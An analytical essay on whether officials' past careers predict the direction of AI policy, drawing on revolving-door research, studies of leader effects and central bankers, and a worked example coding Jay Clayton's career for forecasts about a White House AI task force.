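# Do officials' prior institutional affiliations predict the direction of AI policy?

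## What a career might reveal about future policy

When a president or minister names someone to run an AI agency or task force, observers infer future policy from where that person has worked. They might expect looser rules from a former industry lawyer or stricter testing from a former safety researcher. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the federal center that tests advanced AI models, then chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that the hire would have been significant because Burns came from Anthropic, which was at odds with the Trump administration.

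People in Washington have long used officials' past affiliations to predict policy, a habit summed up in the slogan "personnel is policy". Here, an affiliation is an organisation, sector or profession in which an official worked before taking office, and the direction of policy is whether rules, enforcement, spending or testing become stricter or looser.

### "Personnel is policy"

Popik's *Personnel is policy* traces the saying in print to a newspaper column of 27 November 1981 by the conservative journalist M. Stanton Evans, who blamed most of the Reagan administration's problems on ignoring it. Reagan's supporters did not want Jimmy Carter's people or the moderates who had served Gerald Ford in the government, but few of Reagan's supporters had any experience of government.

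Scot Faulkner, personnel director of Reagan's 1980 campaign, gave the loyalists' account in the Washington Examiner's *Personnel is policy* (2016). The transition's personnel team valued experience over ideology, and Ford alumni came to dominate its shortlists. In early December 1980 Evans convened a coalition, code-named Inchon, that Faulkner says toppled the team and made way for "real Reaganites". The victory was probably less complete than Faulkner remembers, since Evans was still complaining about staffing a year later.

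The early uses can be read as a strong claim that officials have their own effect on policy, whatever the president wants. Richard Viguerie, a conservative publisher whom Popik quotes, said in February 1982 that policy would differ from what Reagan had promised unless the personnel changed.

The saying later became advice on hiring. In *Personnel Is Policy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Moffit (2001) urged the incoming president, George W. Bush, to appoint people for their commitment to his agenda, and called managerial experience and technical expertise no substitute for it. The activist Morton Blackwell made the saying the 26th of his Laws of the Public Policy Process. According to an essay at American Compass, a conservative think tank, the 21st is "An ounce of loyalty is worth a pound of cleverness". If a president follows this advice and picks officials who already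 agree with him, observers can learn little from the officials' old employers beyond what the president has said in public.

### Five links between background and policy

Background and policy could go together for at least five reasons. They differ in the direction they predict and in whether the prediction would survive a change of president, meaning that the same background would still point to the same policy under a new one. (The official may well not survive. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, although, as Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports, it left a Federal Reserve governor in her job the same day while her case continued.)

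Career socialisation is the idea that officials absorb the values of a profession or sector after years of working in it. *The revolving door for political elites* (Wirsching, 2018), a study of central bankers and finance ministers, quotes an old line from organisation theory: "where you stand depends on where you sit". On this view, a veteran of a regulated industry will favour looser policy, even if nothing corrupt happens. *Corruption and the Revolving Door* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2014) uses the term "epistemic capture" for what happens when a regulator who has spent a lifetime among bankers sees things from their point of view.

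Socialisation would lead officials to favour whatever their former sector believes in, which is not always lax policy. Wirsching cites research in which former private bankers were tougher on inflation than other monetary policymakers. AI companies also differ in outlook. Anthropic, as Mitchell notes, refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, so knowing that an official came from the AI industry may not be enough to predict a policy direction at all. Because officials' views are their own, the link between their careers and those views should survive a change of president.

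Personal connections can influence officials whether or not they share a former employer's convictions. Wirsching argues that officials are more likely to take a call from someone they know than from a stranger, and they may sympathise with former colleagues. Connections again predict looser policy, but perhaps for fewer beneficiaries, since an official could favour an old employer and still be hard on its competitors. Ethics rules can also prevent officials from acting on a connection. Mary Jo White had defended large financial institutions before she chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission. As chair, she had to step aside from more than four dozen cases because of her own or her husband's legal work, according to *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019). Connections also outlast a president, though they presumably weaken over time.

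Officials who hope for a later job in the industry have a reason to please it now, even if no one has made them an offer. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, a theoretical paper, argues that a firm may prefer the prospect of a lucrative job to a bribe, because later regulators can see whom it hires but not whom it bribes. When a lenient regulator gets a good job, they learn that the firm rewards leniency. Short terms strengthen the motive. The finance ministers in Wirsching's sample lasted about three years on average and the central bankers about six. This motive predicts looser policy under any president, and it may well be strongest just before a change of president, when appointees expect to be looking for work.

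Competence signalling assumes the same job market but predicts stricter policy, again whoever is president. If firms want to hire regulators with real technical skill but cannot easily tell who has it, a regulator can show skill by being hard on the industry, for instance by winning tough settlements. Ed deHaan, who co-wrote a study of SEC lawyers, told the University of Chicago's business school that the most aggressive of them were "signaling their talent". Wirsching doubts that the mechanism matters much for senior policymakers, whom firms hire mainly for their connections. By that reasoning, it would apply more to an engineer who tests models at an AI agency than to the head of a presidential task force.

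If selection explains the link between officials' backgrounds and policy, the appointer's aims determine both who is chosen and the direction of policy. A president who wants light regulation looks for people who favour it and finds many in industry, while one who wants strict regulation may look in universities or advocacy groups. The link does not last when the president changes, because a successor with other aims would choose other people, or would choose the same sort of person for a different purpose, such as an industry veteran hired to write tough rules that work.

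People also select themselves into careers. Wirsching concedes that some officials may have gone into finance because they already favoured free markets, and so does not claim that the study's results are causal. A forecaster can treat this self-selection much like socialisation, because officials bring their views to the job whether they formed them at 20 or at 45.

### Prediction without causation

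Selection makes it hard to tell how careers affect people. That matters less to a forecaster, who only needs to predict what will happen, but selection still limits how much an official's career can add to a forecast.

Wirsching illustrates socialisation with a 1982 change of leadership at Mexico's central bank. Miguel Mancera, who had worked for several years at the country's largest bank, replaced Carlos Tello as its head. Tello was a Keynesian with a long public-sector career, known as the architect of the plan to nationalise the banks. Under Mancera, policy turned sharply towards deregulation and private ownership.

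Tello's and Mancera's careers fit the policies neatly, but so do the presidents they served. Tello served under José López Portillo, who nationalised the banks. Mancera replaced Tello in December 1982, when a new president, Miguel de la Madrid, took office with different plans for the economy. An observer who knew only the two men's careers would have forecast the change in policy correctly, but Mancera's years at a bank would have added much less for someone who already knew de la Madrid's plans.

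If affiliations predicted policy only because appointers choose officials who suit their aims, an observer who already knew those aims would learn nothing more about future policy from an official's career. For that observer, looser policy would be equally likely whether or not the official came from industry. An affiliation can therefore be a good predictor for someone who has not followed the politics but useless to someone who has.

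Sometimes the press reports a policy's aims before an official is named to carry it out. On 3 October 2026, the press reported that a new White House AI task force would prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). The next day, President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The White House's reported plans therefore already implied light regulation before anyone could predict it from Clayton's years as "a longtime Wall Street lawyer" (Kuttner, 2026).

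Appointers seldom have clear aims for the details of policy. A president can want American companies to lead in AI and have no opinion on which tests a model should pass before release. The official then has discretion over such questions, and their views, contacts and career hopes can affect what they decide. An appointment may also be the first public hint of what the appointer wants. A forecaster should therefore learn most from an official's background when the official has real discretion and the appointer's wishes are either unclear or weak.

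### Ties before office and ties after it

The revolving door is the movement of people, in both directions, between regulators and the firms they regulate. An incoming tie is a link to a regulated firm or sector that predates the official's term. An outgoing tie is a job in that sector after the term ends. Explanations based on socialisation or personal connections concern incoming ties, while those based on hopes of a later job or competence signalling concern outgoing ones. When an official is appointed, a forecaster can see only the incoming ties.

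Having worked in an industry and hoping to work there can affect the same people differently. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied Australian nursing home inspectors and found that those who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes to enforcement. Identification with the industry and sympathy for firms' problems in meeting standards were instead associated with hopes of getting a job there. Inspectors' attitudes are only indirect evidence about ministers' decisions, but the result is a reason not to treat "ties to industry" as one variable.

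Much of the research is about people who left their jobs for private employers. The studies that Chicago Booth surveys cover patent examiners, credit analysts, bank regulators and SEC lawyers, and they reach conflicting conclusions about whether such people were softer or tougher before they left. Cox and Thomas call the research on departing SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. They also think it looks at the wrong people, because several layers of review constrain what staff can do, whereas the heads of the SEC's divisions set the agenda and, since the late 1990s, have increasingly been recruited from the private sector. AI appointments that make the news also usually involve leaders arriving from elsewhere.

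Findings about the jobs officials take after leaving government are also hard to use in a forecast. Employers hire officials after seeing their records, so a link between lenient decisions and a later job may exist because the decisions led to the job. A forecaster has no record to look at yet. An official's previous employer might still be a rough guide to the next one, because some officials go back. White, for example, announced her return to her old law firm almost immediately after she left the SEC.

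### Who makes AI policy

How far any of this applies depends on the post, and "AI official" covers very different ones.

In the United States:

- White House staff steer policy for the president; Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes an adviser at the National Economic Council pushing for federal law to override state AI laws.
- The Super Intelligence Force, Clayton's task force, coordinates federal work on AI and is concentrating on using current law to make companies behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*.
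- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department body that once chose Burns as its director, tests advanced models on $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection and competition law, including against AI companies.
- Congress and the state legislatures pass the statutes.

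In the United Kingdom:

- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on the government's AI policy.
- The AI Security Institute, part of that department, tests advanced models with about eight times CAISSI's budget.
- Existing regulators, such as the communications regulator Ofcom, apply the law to AI in their own fields.

In the European Union:

- The European Commission proposes legislation, and its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
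- The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt the legislation.
- National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules.

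## Defining the forecast and coding the career

A forecaster first has to define an outcome that anyone could check on a given date, and then code the official's career using a rule chosen before the outcome is known. A forecast that AI policy will be "friendlier to industry" under a new official will almost certainly come true, because almost any two years of policy will include something that some AI company likes.

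### Step one: an outcome anyone can check

The number of rules an agency issues is a poor measure of policy direction. Jay Clayton chaired the SEC from May 2017 to December 2020. In his resignation letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *What to know about Jay Clayton, Trump's new pick for intelligence chief* (2026), he credited the agency with over 90 rules in that time. A Stanford Law School biography puts the number at over 70, perhaps because the two counts cover different kinds of rule. Neither count shows whether the rules tightened or loosened regulation.

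In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, a study of the heads of 50 federal agencies, Duchin and Wang (2024) point out that many rules are routine and some repeal older ones. To try to account for this, they took 126,796 rules from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and used the government's agenda of planned rules to establish how important each one was. They then trained a language model to classify the rules as regulatory or deregulatory, using labels from Executive Order 13771, President Trump's 2017 order for agencies to drop two rules for each new one.

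Sorting the text is better than relying on a count, but agencies trying to satisfy that order had a reason to call a rule deregulatory whenever they plausibly could, and a model trained on their labels may overuse that label too. Duchin and Wang also measure how complex rules are by counting words, commands such as "shall" and "must", and logical terms such as "if" and "or". Complexity is a doubtful guide to strictness, because a one-sentence ban can be stricter than a rule with hundreds of pages of exemptions.

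Officials who want to look tough like to cite enforcement actions. When Trump first planned to make Clayton a US attorney, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Intent to Nominate* credited Clayton's SEC with 1,683 enforcement actions in two fiscal years. That figure means little without a comparison to earlier years. A count also gives a billion-dollar settlement the same weight as a case about late paperwork, while adding up the penalties lets a few enormous cases dominate the total. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. In Duchin and Wang's data, agencies whose heads had moved between government and the private sector brought 53% more enforcement actions a year than other agencies, but the dollar value of those actions was 486% higher. Under either measure, a new head gets credit for investigations that a predecessor opened, because cases take years.

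Votes are an attractive measure for commissions and legislatures because they are public and tied to a named person. But members vote only on what the chair or party leadership brings forward, and a commissioner whom the president can remove at will may not be voting freely. Budgets are better evidence of what an agency could do than of how strict it is, and Congress makes the final decision on them.

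Published tests of AI models come closest to the work of a body such as CAISSI. The number published could rise just because companies release more models, or fall because testers keep alarming results private. Tests also don't restrain anyone unless someone is able and willing to act on a bad result.

All of these measures can miss informal policy. For example, a count of final rules would leave out a voluntary accord that ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes as effectively self-policing. In the week before he named Clayton to lead the AI task force, Trump said that AI executives had signed the accord.

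No single measure is good enough, so it makes sense to split a vague claim into several narrow ones. At the end of 2026, someone who believed that AI policy would be friendlier to industry under Clayton's task force could have written:

1. By 31 December 2027, no federal agency will publish a final rule requiring developers to submit advanced AI models for government testing before release.
2. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will announce fewer new cases over AI products in 2027 than in 2026.
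3. CAISSI will publish test results for fewer models in 2027 than in 2026.

Each claim needs rules for judging whether it came true. For the FTC claim, the forecaster has to define an AI product and decide whether a complaint and its later settlement count as one case or two. For the CAISSI claim, the forecaster should specify how to judge the claim if the center merges with another body or changes its name, as it has already done twice. But the claim about a testing rule would probably come true whoever led the task force, so we would learn almost nothing about Clayton if it did.

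One of the three claims can also be true while another is false. Clayton's task force is concentrating on existing law, so 2027 could easily bring many new FTC cases but no testing rule. The missing rule would then support a forecast of "friendlier" policy, while the new cases would count against it. Even "industry" is ambiguous, because a costly testing requirement might suit a large developer that wants fewer small competitors.

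### How much any leader matters

An official's background can improve a forecast based on the appointer's aims only if the official personally affects the outcome. Comparing policy before and after a change of leader is not enough to show whether leaders have such effects, because leaders often leave when things are going badly or someone wants a change of course.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths is more or less random. For each of 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000, they compared average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after the death, leaving out the year of the death. If leaders made no difference, the changes in growth should have been no bigger than each country's ordinary ups and downs would produce.

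They were bigger. The variance of the changes was 31% higher than chance would predict. Jones and Olken convert this into the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average. If the qualities of successive leaders are unrelated, the effect is

θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth (about 6 percentage points), J is the observed variance divided by the variance expected from chance (1.312), and T is the number of years on each side of the death (5). The result is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a lot.

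The effect depended heavily on the leader's power. It was 2.1 points for autocrats, and strongest where there were no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. They also found clear changes in inflation after autocrats died, but at best ambiguous evidence of changes in fiscal and trade policy.

These findings don't make the direction of change predictable. Across the 57 deaths, growth was as likely to get worse as better, the average change was almost exactly zero, and neither the dead leader's age nor time in office predicted the direction. A leader can evidently matter a great deal even if we can't tell from their biography how. The method would also miss real effects if successors closely resembled the people they replaced, which seems quite likely when the same party picks both.

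Easterly and Pennings are more pessimistic about judging individuals. Their *Leader Value Added* finds that few national leaders made a statistically significant contribution to growth, and that many of those who did are unexpected. They also dispute the contrast between autocracies and democracies, finding that autocrats are no more likely than democratic leaders to have made a significant contribution.

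Economies go through good and bad periods, and whoever is in office gets the credit or the blame. To address this problem, Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, first measure how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with who was in charge. They then shuffle the order in which a country's leaders served, keeping the length of each term the same, and measure again. They repeat this many times to estimate how strong an association to expect from luck alone. If the association is clearly stronger in the real order, leaders probably matter.

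For national leaders and economic growth, the real order of leaders explained 27.5% of the variation, while shuffled orders explained 24.4% on average. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the real order. Because shuffled terms also capture some of the leaders' true effects, Berry and Fowler used simulations to interpret the difference. They concluded that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. Like Jones and Olken, they found little sign of an effect in democracies.

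Berry and Fowler's results for American politicians are more useful for forecasting what officials will do. Governors had no detectable effect on incomes or employment, but they did affect state revenue, federal aid and the property crime rate. These effects barely shrank when Berry and Fowler removed average differences between Democrats and Republicans. Mayors had no detectable effect on any outcome measured, including crime, although they appoint police chiefs. Miller, in *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice*, applied the same method to the chief judges of state supreme courts and found no evidence that their leadership affected how often the judges agreed. These null results do not prove that the leaders had no effect. In Berry and Fowler's simulations, the method could not reliably detect leader effects that accounted for only 5% of the variation, and their data on mayors were among their weaker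 datasets.

Whether people carry a way of working from one employer to the next is even more relevant to a forecaster, and the best evidence comes from companies. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two of some 600 large US firms. They tested whether a firm's policies shifted in a characteristic way when a given manager was there, after allowing for lasting differences between firms. Adding the managers' identities raised the explained share of variation by more than four percentage points on average. The share rose from 25% to 36% for the number of acquisitions, but only from 39% to 41% for borrowing.

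Bertrand and Schoar say plainly that they are not estimating the causal effect of managers, because firms do not choose managers at random. Their results seem to support forecasting from a CV, but they may partly reflect how boards hire. A board that has already decided to buy competitors may look for someone with a history of buying companies. Boards might also misread that history, and hire a manager for an acquisitive "style" when he or she merely happened to be at a firm during a wave of acquisitions. Observers of political appointments can make the same mistake when they attribute an institution's actions to an official who happened to work there.

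*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compares chief executive departures that firms chose with those outside their control. It finds large abnormal changes in company policy after the departures firms chose, but none after the others. It also finds no sign that managers take their styles with them to new employers. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 firms between 1990 and 2007 and found no unusual changes in investment, borrowing, asset growth or profitability after chief executives died, fell ill or, in some tests, retired normally.

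Two tests also cast doubt on the statistics behind "style." The 2023 study *Revisiting managerial "style"* randomly reassigned managers in its data to firms where they had never worked and got results about as strong as those from their real careers. Berry and Fowler's shuffling test found an effect of chief executives on only one of nine company outcomes, the amount of cash held.

Chief executives do sometimes matter. Fee and colleagues found that firms changed more after chosen departures when they could probably draw on a deeper pool of candidates. They think this suggests that boards pick people for their styles and get what they wanted. On that reading, the new chief executive does change policy, but in a direction the board intended when it made the hire.

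These studies suggest testing an official's discretion by asking whether the outcome would change if a deputy unexpectedly took over under the same president, statutes and budget. If it would, the official's own history is worth studying. If it would change only when the president deliberately chose a different sort of person, a forecaster should study the president instead.

How much an official can change depends on the outcome as well as the office. A governor has more say over taxes than over jobs, and an AI official has more say over which models to test than over how fast the industry grows. In the three claims above, a rule on testing would need a legal basis and, in practice, the White House's consent. The FTC decides which cases to bring, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on Clayton's task force but does not work for Clayton. CAISI's director probably has some freedom over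 which models to test and what to publish. Clayton runs neither the FTC nor CAISI, and ABC News reports that the task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Unless Trump leaves AI policy largely to Clayton, replacing Clayton with a deputy would probably not change any of the three outcomes very much.

### Step two: a code for the career

Where the official has discretion, the forecaster still has to decide which part of a long career counts. The agency heads in Duchin and Wang's sample were appointed at an average age of 54, after an average of 13.4 years in the private sector and 16 years in government. About 69% had worked in the private sector. A yes-or-no code for private-sector experience therefore puts most agency heads in the same group, and it groups a former bank lawyer with a former software company employee.

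The choice of affiliation should depend on why the forecaster expects it to matter. If the forecaster thinks that years of work in a profession shape a person's views, the longest job is the natural one to code. If the concern is personal connections, the relevant jobs are those, however brief, at organisations that the official's decisions will affect.

The same reasoning applies to how far back in an official's career to look. Views formed over 20 years may well last, so a forecaster relying on them needs no cut-off. Connections fade, so a window of two or three years before the appointment seems more sensible for them, though the exact length is a judgment call.

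A minimum length of service helps exclude short stints. Bertrand and Schoar counted managers only if they had stayed at least three years at each firm, to give them time to affect it, and their results were weaker when they dropped the requirement. A three-year minimum would be strict for Washington, where many people leave a post sooner. Duchin and Wang were much less strict about the agency posts they studied, excluding only temporary heads who served less than six months.

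Seniority matters because the partner who runs a firm has more contacts than a first-year associate and more reason to share the firm's outlook. The former senior managers among Makkai and Braithwaite's nursing home inspectors fit that pattern. Duchin and Wang rank jobs by how rare the title is relative to the size of the company, so the sole chief executive of a huge firm ranks near the top. This method works for ordinary jobs but badly for boards, because an independent chair has a very rare title but may spend only a few days a month at the company.

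A tie to a firm also differs from a tie to a sector. Someone who worked at one AI developer might favour that developer, favour AI companies in general, or dislike its competitors. Lawyers and consultants are harder to code because the ties that matter may be to clients their firms don't disclose.

### Clayton's career, coded several ways

According to Clayton's sworn answers in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees* (2026), he joined Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm, in October 1995 and stayed until he took over the SEC in 2017. The Washington Examiner reports that he led large merger cases there and helped with JPMorgan Chase's purchase of Bear Stearns. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Jay Clayton and Jeff Wall to Rejoin Sullivan and Cromwell* announced his return after the SEC as a senior policy adviser and his seat on the board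 of Apollo Global Management, an investment company he later chaired.

He also joined the board of American Express and advised several investment and cryptocurrency businesses. The last of these private posts ended in April 2025, when he became US attorney in Manhattan, the chief federal prosecutor there. The Senate later confirmed him as director of national intelligence by 51 to 47, as GovConWire's *Jay Clayton Confirmed as Director of National Intelligence* reports. He had held that post for less than three months when Trump put him in charge of the AI task force on 4 October 2026.

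The record is worth checking against the profiles. The Examiner reports that Clayton spent nearly two decades at Sullivan & Cromwell, but the dates in the questionnaire add up to more than 25 years when his second period there is included. The questionnaire lists no AI developer among his employers, and his only obvious computing job, as an analyst and programmer at a distribution company, ended in 1993.

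The following rules for coding a career are all defensible, but they lead to different forecasts. Each forecast assumes that officials favour the methods and priorities of the job that the rule selects.

| Coding rule | What it picks out | Prediction for AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Longest affiliation | Corporate law, over 25 years | Looser rules, because business lawyers tend to see regulation as their clients do |
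| Longest government post | SEC chair, about three and a half years | More disclosure by companies and some action against fraud, but few limits on what they build |
| Last post before joining the intelligence service | Federal prosecutor, over a year | More cases under existing law |
| Post held when the task force began | Director of national intelligence, under three months | Stricter testing for security threats, with more of the results kept secret |
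| Any job at an AI developer | None | No change from the base rate |

The predictions complicate the three claims. If the prosecutor's background matters most, the FTC claim should fail because the agency would bring more cases. If the intelligence post matters most, the CAISSI claim could easily come true, but because testers were keeping results secret rather than because anyone had gone easy on industry.

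Small changes to a rule can matter as much as the choice between jobs. Clayton left Apollo, American Express and Sullivan & Cromwell about 18 months before his task force appointment. Counting ties from the two years before the appointment would include all three and make him look like a man from finance, while a one-year window would include only his government work.

Which affiliations count as prior also depends on the forecast's starting date. Clayton's job as director of national intelligence counts in a forecast about the task force, but not in a forecast about his work as director.

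Researchers can agree on how to code a career and still disagree about what the code predicts. Most people would expect an SEC chair from Wall Street, such as Clayton, to go easy on companies, and the Examiner does describe his policies there as pro-business. It also says that his SEC cracked down on misconduct and took a strong line on cryptocurrency, then a new technology with a powerful lobby. Duchin and Wang's enforcement figures would also suggest stricter policy from someone with Clayton's private-sector experience.

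### Why the code has to come first

Some of these codings predict looser policy and others stricter, so someone who waits to see what happens can always find one that was right. They can cite Clayton's work as a prosecutor if the task force brings a string of cases, or his work as a Wall Street lawyer if it does little. Reporters and columnists already choose among the labels. Kuttner accurately called him a longtime Wall Street lawyer, while Combs (2026), in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, just as accurately presented him as the intelligence director and a former SEC chair.

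The problem remains with more officials. Suppose a researcher has records for a few dozen of them, and their backgrounds are unrelated to policy. With one coding and one outcome, chosen in advance, there is a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant link at the usual threshold. Five codings and three outcomes allow 15 tests. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. In practice the codings overlap, so the probability would be lower, but still well above 5%. Berry and Fowler warn that their own method gives misleading results if researchers choose the specification after looking at the data or report only the tests that worked.

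Before an official starts work, the forecaster should write down and date the outcome to be forecast, the direction predicted, the source that will settle it, the deadline and the rule for coding the official's career. It helps if a second person, who does not know the outcome, codes the career from the CV. The same rule should apply to every official in the comparison. Otherwise, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a given background is when policy loosens than when it does not.

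For AI posts, a reasonable default might be to count a job if the official held a senior role for at least three of the previous ten years at an organisation that stands to gain or lose from the outcome in question. Ties to particular firms should go in a separate column from ties to a sector. Nobody has shown that this rule predicts AI policy better than the alternatives. Its main merit is that two people applying it to the same CV should usually get the same result.

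For the claim about a testing rule, Clayton's positions at Sullivan & Cromwell and Apollo meet the length and seniority requirements. But his employment record does not show whether either firm would gain or lose much from mandatory tests of AI models, and his client list is blacked out in the Senate committee's published copy. He should therefore be coded as "no known tie to an AI developer", and a forecaster who uses that code should stay close to the base rate.

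## Finance: central bankers and finance ministers

Too few people have run an AI agency for anyone to test a coding rule on them. Finance has a much longer record, and economists have coded the careers of hundreds of central bank governors and finance ministers and compared them with changes in banking rules and interest rates.

Many central banks regulate banks as well as set interest rates. *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?* (Mishra and Reshef, 2019) cites a 2012 survey of 145 countries, in which two-thirds of the central banks regulated the banking system and almost a quarter regulated securities and insurance markets. A governor without formal power over banking rules can still influence them through speeches and political contacts, as Alan Greenspan did when he argued for deregulation as chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed).

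### Former financiers and banking rules

Mishra and Reshef collected the CVs of central bank governors around the world who served between 1970 and 2011. About 20% had worked in the financial sector before taking office, according to a summary of the paper. After accounting for each government's political orientation, recent crises and the state of the economy, Mishra and Reshef found that countries deregulated finance 50% faster each year under governors with a background in private finance. The gap was larger in countries with tight financial regulation, which had more left to loosen.

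In Mishra and Reshef's results, governors who had worked at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also tended to preside over more deregulation, while those who had worked at the United Nations or the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, presided over less. Mishra and Reshef link the IMF result to the "Washington Consensus", a set of market-friendly reforms, and the BIS result to that institution's concern with risks to the whole financial system. A researcher who coded all three employers as "international organisation" might have found no effect. The label "AI researcher" could easily be too broad in the same way, since it covers people who made models more capable and people who tested them for dangers.

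It is harder to tell what the finance code measures. It applies to both Greenspan and his predecessor, Paul Volcker. Volcker worked at Chase Manhattan Bank twice and rose to vice president. Greenspan's only finance job was his first, during graduate school, and he then worked mostly at his own consulting firm. A rule requiring a senior finance role in three of the previous ten years would exclude him. Yet Greenspan is the one famous for deregulation, and his job during graduate school seems unlikely to explain his support for it.

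Mishra and Reshef say they cannot assert causality, and note that a government that wants deregulation may choose a financier to carry it out.

### A second study, with finance ministers

Wirsching repeated the exercise for democratic periods in 32 OECD countries between 1973 and 2005, and added finance ministers. About 30% of the 165 governors and 16% of the 392 ministers in the data had worked in finance.

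The outcome is an index of financial deregulation that runs from 0 to 1. It averages two scores, one for securities markets and one for banking. The securities score reflects such things as whether foreigners can buy domestic shares. The banking score covers capital controls, interest rate controls, barriers to new banks, state ownership and the quality of supervision. A country's "reform" in a given year is the change in its index from the year before.

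Wirsching tests whether the index rose by more in years when the official in charge had a finance background. The regression compares each country with itself over time, so a country that always deregulates quickly does not distort the result. It also removes swings that affected every country in the same year, and controls for how deregulated the country already was, because a country near 1 on the index has little left to deregulate. The full version adds controls for the official's education, the prime minister's party, any banking crisis in the previous year, reforms in neighbouring countries, IMF programmes and EU membership.

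For governors, that difference is 0.013 a year, about 83% of the average yearly reform of 0.0157 under governors who had never worked in finance. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.027, and is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. For finance ministers, the estimate is zero.

| Wirsching's test | Extra deregulation a year with a finance background | Standard error |
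|---|---|---|
| Governors, all controls | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| Governors, with the finance minister's background and party added | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Governors, reform one year later | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Governors, reform five years later | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Finance ministers, all controls | 0.000 | 0.006 |

The estimates for later years give reason to doubt that governors deregulated because of their outlook. Governors served about six years on average, so most of those in office one year were still there the next. If their outlook were the cause, the link with the following year's reform should have been nearly as strong as the link with the same year's, but it was not. Wirsching concludes that the immediate association matters most. Another possibility is that governments tend to appoint financiers when a reform is already on its way, and we cannot tell from the data which explanation is right.

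The result also depends on how reforms are coded in years with two governors. Wirsching credited the reform in such a year to the governor who served longer. Crediting it to the first governor instead reduced the estimate to about 0.01 in the simpler regressions, where it was no longer significant, although it stayed at 0.013 with all the controls. Wirsching attributes the weaker results to noise, because the first governor of the year may have left in January.

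The two studies probably include many of the same governors, so they are not independent confirmations of each other. According to Wirsching, an earlier version of Mishra and Reshef's paper analysed 74 countries over the same years, 1973 to 2005.

Deregulation was the norm in these decades. The average of 0.0157 under governors from outside finance is positive, so rules were loosening under both kinds of governor. A finance background predicted the pace of change more than its direction. A forecaster in 1990 should probably have expected a country's banking rules to be looser in five years, whoever ran the central bank.

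We also don't know whether the link holds when rules are getting tighter, because Wirsching's data end before the 2008 financial crisis. Ben Bernanke, who led the Fed through that crisis, had never worked in finance and afterwards called for bans on some financial products. That fits the pattern, but the crisis had changed what many people wanted, including people from banks.

Governors with a graduate degree from an Ivy League university were associated with 0.029 more deregulation a year, which is over twice the estimate for a finance background and significant at the 5% level. Such governors account for only about 6% of the country-years in the data, so one or two energetic reformers can produce a result like this. The estimate also fell substantially when Wirsching widened the category to other universities.

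### Checking "three times more"

The abstract of Mishra and Reshef's paper associates a governor from finance with "three times more deregulation" over an average term of 5.6 years than a governor without that experience, a much more striking figure than 50%.

The two figures are hard to reconcile. If one governor deregulates 1.5 times as fast as another and both serve the same length of time, whether 5.6 years or any other term, the first will have deregulated 1.5 times as much by the end.

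The larger figure probably comes from multiplying the yearly increase by the length of the term: 0.5 × 5.6 = 2.8, or roughly three. Wirsching takes the same step in a footnote, and cites Mishra and Reshef for a similar analysis:

6.2 × 0.013 / 0.0157 = 5.1

Here 6.2 is the average term in years. The top of the fraction is the extra deregulation over a governor's whole term, but the bottom is what an ordinary governor achieves in a single year. The answer therefore means that a governor from finance adds, over a full term, about as much deregulation as an ordinary governor would produce in five years. Wirsching instead describes it as raising reforms "by about five times". Comparing whole terms with whole terms gives

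6.2 × (0.0157 + 0.013) / (6.2 × 0.0157) = 1.8

This account of how Mishra and Reshef calculated their figure is an inference, but the arithmetic fits closely. If it is right, a forecaster should use 1.5 from their study and 1.8 from Wirsching's instead of three and five. Even these smaller ratios compare average speeds of reform, not the odds that a particular official will loosen a particular rule.

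The effect would also be hard to see in any one country. Wirsching's estimate adds up to about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 index over an average term. Yearly reform had a standard deviation of 0.049 across the sample, nearly four times the estimated yearly effect of the governor's background. An observer of one former banker's term as governor could easily see no unusual deregulation, or see a great deal of it for unrelated reasons.

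### Why finance ministers might differ

Wirsching suggests that finance ministers have often spent long enough in public life for the effect of an earlier career to fade. Norman Lamont had been an investment manager at N M Rothschild & Sons, but spent more than ten years in public posts before becoming Britain's chancellor in 1990. Central bank governors more often come straight from the private sector. If Wirsching is right, this supports a time limit on which past jobs count when coding an official's career, even for views formed over many years.

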